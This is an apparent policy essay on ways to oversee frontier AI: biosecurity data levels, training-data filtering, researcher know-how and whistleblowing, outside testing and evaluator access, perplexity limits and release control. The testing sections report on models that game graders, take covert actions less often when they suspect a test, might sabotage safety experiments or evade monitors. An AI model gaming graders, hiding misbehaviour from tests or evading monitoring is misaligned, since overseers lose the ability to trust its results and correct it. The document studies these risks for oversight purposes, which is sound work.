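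One proposal sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much the data could help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data falls into level 0 and would stay open. Access would require a managed service at level 1, proof of identity at level 2 and approval for a particular use at level 3. Level 4, which covers data on what makes a virus more dangerous than its known forms, would add screening in advance.

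For the upper levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and take away only results that somebody has checked. Medical researchers already work this way with patient records, as in England's OpenSAFELY. A model that learned from the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside. This arrangement addresses the copy problem because the user never receives a copy.

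The plan covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The rules would also bind private laboratories, many of which escape existing US biosafety policy because it applies only to institutions with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the plan can't work in the long run unless other countries with major laboratories adopt similar rules.

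The Axios article *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues more cautiously say that the researchers endorsed data controls, which the five levels are meant to help design. A related article in Science, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), also proposes restricting a narrow set of data, with governments regularly reassessing the restrictions. US policy is moving in the opposite direction. Axios notes that the White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI systems on huge scientific datasets to speed up research.

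*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the objection that restrictions could slow the response to a new virus, when scientists need to share data quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That helps once the outbreak is under way, but someone has to declare it, and in the first weeks it may not be clear that there is one. A fast, automatic rule for lifting the restrictions would matter as much as the restrictions.

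### What happens when developers leave data out

The proposal assumes that a model trained without hazardous data will lack the hazardous ability. Several teams have tested this by removing such data before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on sensitive biological topics out of the pretraining data of language models. The models kept their general abilities but did badly on proxy tests of dangerous knowledge, and they resisted a good deal of further training meant to restore that knowledge.

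In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a full dataset and on versions with some or all viral proteins removed. The models trained on filtered data did worse on viral proteins than those trained on the full dataset, and about as well on nearly everything else.

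The gap grew as the models got larger. Maiwald and colleagues measured how much models improved at predicting the effects of mutations from the smallest size to the largest. On viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, though with a wide margin of error. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much. In this experiment, the bigger models mostly didn't work out the missing material from everything else they had learned.

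However, filtering is a weak protection for a model with open weights, because anyone who has the missing data can cheaply restore most of the lost ability by training the model further. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that safety may also require controlling access to the models or the data. They see some promise in controlling data, because their models needed examples from a family of viruses to do well on it and didn't readily generalise from other families.

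They trained only one model for each combination of size and dataset, all of the same design, and measured scientific predictions rather than the ability to cause harm. A less encouraging review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), recommends excluding sensitive data but describes tests in which a protein model kept some of the ability its developers had tried to remove. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that some models make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone, without the experimental results that the upper levels are meant to protect. If that becomes common, the levels will need to be redrawn.

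Developers also need to agree on what to leave out of training data. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for AI models, sorts biological topics into three groups. Developers would leave out the most dangerous topics, a tiny share of the total, and their models would refuse to discuss them with ordinary users. Verified scientists could ask about the second group, and anyone could ask about the third.

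A developer could carefully filter its human-written text and then add text from an unfiltered model, which might put the excluded knowledge back, so the filter has to cover generated text too. But outside control looks most durable for new laboratory data, because a model can't reliably generate the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

### Records of real use

People who use AI products leave records of what they asked for, which suggestions they accepted and where the software failed. A simulated office can only approximate these records. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can use its customers' data to build training tasks.

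Some companies sell such records. Huxiu's sources quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420) for one record of a user's behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. The founder of a profitable AI application told Huxiu that a friend at DeepSeek had advised him to stop making products and sell data. These prices come from unnamed insiders, but they are close to those Barber and Denain heard for tasks. They suggest that developers can't yet simulate all the data they want.

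User records strengthen the companies that already have the most users, because newcomers have to buy the kind of data these companies collect in the course of business. The records also give outsiders some control. Privacy laws in many countries already cover personal information, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that authorities could use these laws to keep private files and call transcripts out of training. Companies can also refuse access. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

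This control has gaps. A developer collects records from its own customers on its own computers, so there may be no sale or transfer for a regulator to notice. It can also have a model rewrite a customer's session as a fictional task with the names removed. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that Europe's data protection law doesn't explicitly address synthetic data, so the status of such a task may be unclear. Records can also leak. Huxiu reports that Mercor lost four terabytes of data in a breach, which led to a class action and led Meta to suspend its work with the company.

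### What disclosure laws ask about synthetic data

Lawmakers have begun to require developers to describe their training data. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of this data using the European Commission's template. They must say whether they trained the model on synthetic data and, if so, what type it was and which models generated it. The template also has a section on data from users.

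California asks for less. Under AB 2013, in force since January 2026, developers of generative AI must post a general description of their training datasets on their websites, including whether they used synthetic data generation. Explaining why they needed the synthetic data is optional.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require disclosure to the regulator rather than the public. A provider under inspection must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data and how people labelled it. The rules have no separate category for synthetic data. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content, including hidden ones in a file's metadata. These labels may help developers recognise machine-written material collected from the web, but they provide little information about rollouts that never leave the company.

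A developer can comply with the European and Californian rules on synthetic data without telling the public much about what its model practised. Almost every leading developer would say it used synthetic data. To tell whether a model had practised breaking into computer networks, for example, an outsider would need to know which environments it trained in, what the graders rewarded and how many rollouts the developer kept.

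Hausenloy and colleagues propose a form of reporting that comes closer to this, because developers would give the datasets themselves to an auditor in confidence. They acknowledge that governments would need far more technical staff to understand the datasets. No team could read all 3.2 trillion tokens of rollouts in the earlier worked example, so an auditor would have to start with the tasks and graders, which are far fewer, then search the rollouts with software and read a sample.

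## The case for acting through researchers and their know-how

An auditor trying to understand a developer's tasks and graders would soon need to talk to the people who built them, and those people may themselves be a lever. The argument is that once models can generate training data and anyone can read the basic algorithms, a new developer mainly lacks staff who can make a large training run work.

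In 2024, DeepSeek published the one-line formula that turned 64 scores into 64 advantages. The formula doesn't help anyone choose a million tasks of suitable difficulty, notice that the model has begun to exploit a grader, or find out why a run across thousands of chips has stopped improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a chain of such work, from designing an improvement and testing it at scale to catching bugs and adding it to the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. People learn much of this on the job, at the few companies that can afford the runs.

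Know-how meets some of Sastry and colleagues' four tests better than others. Companies know whom they employ, and few of them employ people with experience of the largest training runs. But nobody can count know-how the way they can count chips. It is also hard to withhold, because the copy problem applies here too, though more slowly. A researcher can resign and teach it to a new employer while former colleagues keep using it.

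Governments can act through researchers by competing for them or holding them back, by limiting what they pass on, or by learning from them what a developer is doing. Only the last gives anyone oversight of the developer.

### Where the researchers are

The think tank MacroPolo, in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), treated researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as roughly the top fifth of the field. In 2022, 42% of them worked in the United States and 28% in China, compared with 59% and 11% in 2019. Nearly half of the 2022 group had taken their first degree in China.

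These figures show where published researchers work, which is only loosely related to who can run a large training effort. Many of these researchers are academics who have never taken part in one, and companies often don't let the people who have taken part publish.

Other studies followed individuals. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, looked up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. This is good evidence that established researchers tend to stay, but it doesn't measure how many younger people have since decided not to come.

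In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Zegart and Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. American visa policy therefore could not have affected most of the team. But this count weights all researchers equally, and a handful with foreign experience may have contributed disproportionately.

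Researchers also move between companies, sometimes for enormous sums. In June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was complaining about a competitor, so the figure may be unreliable, but no company would offer close to that much for skills it could easily find elsewhere.

### Visas and travel bans

The United States has long benefited from researchers from other countries, but it has recently made it harder for some of them to come. In 2020, President Trump suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025, he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled workers, if the worker is outside the country. The fee was initially set to last one year.

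China is trying to stop its researchers from leaving. *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026), cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to travel abroad since earlier this year. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. Such controls used to apply mostly to managers of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some prominent academics. The controls are not a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many families they affect.

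Under separate rules that took effect on 15 September, China can bar citizens who break its rules on importing and exporting technology from leaving the country if the authorities think they may endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that the rules have alarmed ordinary citizens and foreign businesses.

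Officials' worries grew after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo. But the restrictions may also drive people away, because students who expect to need permission later have a good reason to leave now. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, notes that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad.

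Pushing researchers out risks sending their know-how to another country. In the 1950s, the US government suspected the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of being a communist, kept him from leaving for five years, and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme.

Defenders of travel controls can reply that the controls need to cover only a few people with unusual knowledge, and that governments already accept similar limits for nuclear scientists. This argument would be more persuasive if the authorities published clear criteria and allowed appeals. Even then, keeping a researcher in Hangzhou instead of California affects which country gains from the work but does not make the work safer.

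### Controlling what researchers pass on

Export rules can cover knowledge as well as goods. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people work in the same California office, so an employer may need a licence before letting a foreign engineer see certain designs. These rules mostly concern how to design and make advanced chips, so the government would have to define which training methods to add. They also exempt published information, so the government can no longer control a method once a paper describes it.

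Methods spread partly through papers and partly through researchers changing jobs. California doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Companies can sue over stolen trade secrets, but a court can't easily tell a stolen secret from a researcher's general sense of what tends to work.

Supporters of controls can fairly answer that a delay is worth having. A paper may give the algorithm but leave out the versions that failed, and one new employee rarely knows every part of a training run. Secrecy probably protects this practical knowledge better than it protects ideas, which a competitor may guess after hearing that something worked.

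But secrecy also hides the work from overseers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the non-profit evaluator METR unusually deep access to study how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

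That is a legitimate reason, and a government worried about know-how spreading should want companies to be careful. But the public then has to accept METR's conclusions without seeing much of their basis. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Confidential disclosure to a government would protect the know-how better than publication, if the government could keep it secret.

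### Employees as witnesses

When a company makes its own training data, its employees may be the only people who know what the model was trained on. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence available to outsiders on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Employees who are willing to talk can fill some of the gaps.

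Employees have had good reasons to keep quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking developers to let staff raise concerns without retaliation.

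California's SB 53 now gives some researchers legal protection. Developers above its compute threshold may not punish certain employees for telling state or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law, or use contracts to stop them from doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

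SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer who builds graders and notices that the company is training a model to break into networks, or a contractor who writes the tasks. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, but a dangerous training run may not break any law. Extending SB 53 to the people who build environments looks like an easy improvement, since they have so much of the relevant knowledge.

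Professional duties could complement legal protection. In many countries an engineer who signs off a bridge needs a licence, and can lose it for ignoring a danger. AI researchers have no equivalent. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, tells members in its code of ethics to report signs of risk that might result in harm, but researchers don't have to join, and a company can employ someone the society has expelled. A licensing system would give researchers firmer grounds for refusing an order. It would also need agreed standards for safe training, which the field is still working out.

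### AI takes over part of the work

Both the scarcity of researchers and their value as witnesses depend on people doing the research, and AI does a growing share of it. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often its agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) finish tasks from its researchers without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

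Some of the improvement may reflect the choice of tasks, since researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate accordingly. The average also covers very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put the share of the company's AI research and development led by Claude at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own.

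凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The resulting index weights tasks by the human time they take. It shows that who does routine and moderately difficult work is changing fast, but Claude was rating its own contribution and may have made errors that Anthropic shares. The index also can't show how much this change speeds up research.

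METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no comparison group of researchers working without AI, so other causes may have contributed.

Choosing what to work on has been slower to change. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents wrote, and that people still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. When Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed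 behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Less scarce, and fewer witnesses

For now, automation might make the best researchers more valuable. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become bottlenecks, which would increase demand for people with good judgement. But if agents learn that work too, a company could do without many of the specialists it now competes for. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. A rival that could rent similar agents would get some of the know-how it lacks without hiring anyone, so visa rules and travel bans would achieve much less.

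The effect on oversight, by contrast, doesn't depend on rivals catching up. Suppose ten engineers build environments that teach a model to attack computer networks. Any of them could object, refuse to continue or call the authorities. If two engineers do the same work with AI agents, only two people can raise an alarm. Anonymous reporting also protects them less, since their employer would have just two suspects.

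Colleagues may also see less of each other's work. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now post in one of its main technical support channels, and that one team has stopped holding office hours because agents solve so many of the problems. This saves time, but people outside a project also used to hear about it through those conversations.

AI agents could in principle report wrongdoing themselves, but the company that trains them decides whether they do, and they may also be a source of the danger. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage safety experiments or poison the training of later models. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work for further examination each week, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer.

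Agents leave a much fuller record than people do. An investigator could search the logs for every command an agent ran, whereas an engineer may forget a conversation or decline to describe it. The logs could make up for some of the lost witnesses if outsiders had a right to read them. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

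## The case for testing models with outside access

Supporters of testing argue that overseers should find out what a model can do and how it behaves, regardless of what data it was trained on. A model that can break into a bank's computers is equally dangerous whether it learned from human-written manuals or from a million attempts on a simulated network.

Testing also avoids a weakness of compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons for longer or samples many answers. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is below both the EU and Californian thresholds, but a test could still reveal the ability, provided the testers let the model run for as long as a determined user would.

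A test result is binding only if a law, a contract or the developer's own policy attaches consequences to it. Its value also depends heavily on what the developer lets the testers see.

### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, testers can only send queries to the finished model, as customers do. They can measure how often it solves a set of problems and look for requests that get past its refusals, but they learn little from a refusal about what the model can do. Testers may have only a few weeks, while users will have months and better techniques, and may draw out abilities that the testers missed.

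The next level is access to a model without safeguards. The developer turns off the filters on inputs and outputs, or supplies a version that was never trained to refuse. Testers can then measure the model's underlying ability, which matters because somebody may later defeat the safeguards or steal the weights. Google DeepMind has let some outside testers turn its filters down or off.

Testers with access to the weights can train the model further to see whether a suppressed ability returns. They can also study its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, for information its answers don't reveal. For instance, a particular pattern might appear whenever the model treats a situation as a test. These methods are still imperfect, and researchers can easily misread such a pattern.

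The highest level covers how the developer made the model, including the environments, graders and rollouts, each rollout's score, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Suppose a model has learned to fix bugs by copying the answer from a later version of the repository. A tester who can only query the model may see nothing more than that the fixes work. The training records could show that the grader gave full marks to thousands of copied fixes, and the checkpoints could show when the copying began.

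### What training records show

Unlike web text, rollouts have no public copy that outsiders can search, so the developer's records are the main evidence of what a model practised. These records are also more informative than an archive of web pages because their scores show which behaviour the training made more likely, rather than just what the model might have picked up.

Apollo Research, an evaluator based in London, studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support:

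- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would notice if the model reasoned about it.

Testers need training records to examine the first claim, but not the second. The first matters because reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training went on. A test of the finished model might expose that tendency, but finding the cause requires examining the graders.

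Records also let testers start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught problems like the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage before release.

The volume of records is a serious obstacle. A million tasks with 64 attempts each produce 64 million rollouts. If one in 10,000 rewarded subversion, there would be 6,400 bad examples, but a random sample of 1,000 rollouts would have only a 10% chance of including even one. For a 95% chance, an evaluator would have to check about 30,000. At 50,000 tokens each, that is 1.5 billion tokens, so the evaluator would need software, probably another AI model, to do most of the reading. The evaluator could narrow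 the search by starting with the graders.

### Who can test, and on what legal footing

Of the main public testing bodies, the EU's AI Office has the clearest legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance with the AI Act if the provider's documents don't settle the question. The Commission can demand access through the provider's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts. A provider that refuses access risks a fine.

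The Act's provision on access doesn't mention environments or reward records, but the Commission has good grounds to ask about them because providers have to document their training process and data. The Commission's position on unreleased models is less clear. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for AI systems used inside a company, but says the practical side of those duties is still undeveloped.

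The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has relied on agreements with companies for access to their models. The institute develops standards and doesn't regulate AI companies. In August 2024, when the centre had a different name, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, also tests models that companies choose to share. Ansari's September 2026 survey lists the UK's code of practice for advanced AI as non-statutory. A company may hesitate to offend a government, but it can still negotiate what voluntary access includes.

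California's SB 53 requires disclosure about outside testing, but not the testing itself. Large developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that no outsider was involved.

Private evaluators have recently obtained the deepest access, again by agreement. In September, leading AI companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. One, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than outside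 assessment.

| Evaluator | Access | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Models and source code on demand, plus documents on training | Law |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that companies agree to share | Agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share | Agreement |
| METR, at OpenAI | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Agreement |
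| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes to training | Agreement |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and past training transcripts | Agreement |

METR and Apollo Research have access to some of the most useful records, but the body with the strongest legal powers has no explicit right to them. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run, but the agreement covers only that run.

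### How test results can mislead

Any benchmark (a standard set of test problems) with an automatic grader can also serve as a training environment. A developer can have a model write 10,000 problems in the same style and train on those, and a search of the training data for copied questions would find nothing. Copied test material ends up in training data too. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it reported that leading models could reproduce some of the original bug fixes from memory.

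How much a model's practice on a test matters depends on what the test measures. Practice on a test of hacking ability may make the model look more dangerous than it is, but this errs on the side of caution and is a less serious mistake than making the model look safer than it is, as practice on a test of honesty may do. Evaluators can write new problems and keep them secret, although a developer may see the problems once they have run on its servers. Evaluators with access to training records can also compare a test with the tasks the model practised and give less weight to results on familiar ones.

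Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside testing.

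Evaluators can rely less on staged tests. Apollo Research plans to look for subversion in OpenAI's internal use of its models, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Training records may show whether graders rewarded a model for spotting tests. Researchers can also try to suppress the internal signs that a model recognises a test and see whether its behaviour changes. These methods can't guarantee that a model will behave well in untested situations, but they provide much better evidence than a score on a familiar test.

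A model with a high score can also be unreliable. It may answer nearly every question correctly on a single try but get some wrong when testers repeat or slightly reword them. Small failure rates add up in long tasks. An agent with a 97% chance of getting each step right will complete 100 independent steps without an error only about 5% of the time.

A test should measure whatever matters for the danger in question. An attacker can usually try again, so a test of hacking ability should count the best of many attempts. A single failure of a safeguard may be enough to cause harm, and a filter that blocks 99% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100.

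### Testers still depend on developers

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will not see its findings on the models for which outside evidence is scarcest.

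The terms partly protect Transluce's independence. It takes no payment from OpenAI, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and can likewise explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that limits on access could still prevent a definite finding. Publishing those limits helps readers judge an evaluator's report, but the evaluator still can't assess records it hasn't seen.

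Ball proposes giving companies a stronger reason to cooperate. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that opt in and meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect them from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Several bodies would compete, and Ball includes safeguards to stop them from attracting developers by being lenient. The legal protection could be valuable enough to persuade developers to grant real access. But a developer with something to hide could stay out and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits, so a voluntary scheme can't replace a legal duty where the dangers are gravest.

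A legal duty has its own risks. Inspectors with access to environments and graders would learn some of a company's most valuable secrets, and could leak them or take them to a later job. OpenAI's arrangement reduces these risks through on-site work and vetted staff, and a government could use the same arrangement without letting the company decide what inspectors may see.

### A limit on perplexity

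In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist calls on developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower number means better prediction. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

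loss = average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. Those figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

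Perplexity has some advantages over training computation as a measure. A better algorithm can bring a model under a compute threshold by reaching the same perplexity with less computation. The measure also works whether the pretraining text came from people or from another model. Pachocki argues that later training mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from pretraining.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improve. They argue that without shared rules, careful companies fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen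 to a company that crossed it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, as figures reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, show. The last column is Anthropic's own index of general capability.

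| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so a limit based on loss would have some effect, but it would have missed most of the progress of those years.

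Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift a model's measured perplexity by changing how they train it or how they format the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. More subtly, a developer could make a model give odds of one in a million to fewer than 2% of the correct tokens. Its loss could then rise from 0.76 to 0.99, which would make one of the newest models look like GPT-3.5.

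The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. This is a serious problem when models generate their own training data, because developers could keep the same base model and put more computing into rollouts without changing the pretraining figure that outsiders monitor. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone.

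They still support a limit, because it would slow one source of progress and set a standard that others could improve. They also think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test, which would address Kaplan's point that companies can't compare levels directly because each measures loss on its own code. They worry more that developers would keep improving their algorithms under the limit, then advance suddenly if somebody lifted or broke it.

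Kaplan would track several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measures cover reinforcement learning, but developers could game some of them too, for example by training on similar tests. Larsen and colleagues say auditors of a perplexity limit would have to read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Kaplan also raises the idea of evaluators working inside the companies. Neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief, even though OpenAI already has evaluators working on its premises.

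## The case for control at release and use

Test results need consequences, and supporters of control at release and use think most of them should affect who can use a model and on what terms. They argue that most of the harm from a model, and nearly all of the income, comes when people use it, and that the same conditions can apply whether the developer trained it on books or on data generated by its own models.

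A developer that can keep its training data secret still can't hide sales to millions of customers, because accounts, payments and contracts leave records. A government that can stop those sales has strong leverage over the company, even if the country has no large data centres. As Ansari points out, much of the world can regulate only the use of AI, because the training happens elsewhere.

### Deciding whether to release a model, and to whom

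The developer decides whether to release a model, unless a government has the power to stop it. In a staged release, the developer gives a few users access first and adds others later. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It first gave access to only a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for wider access.

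Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its safeguards are meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

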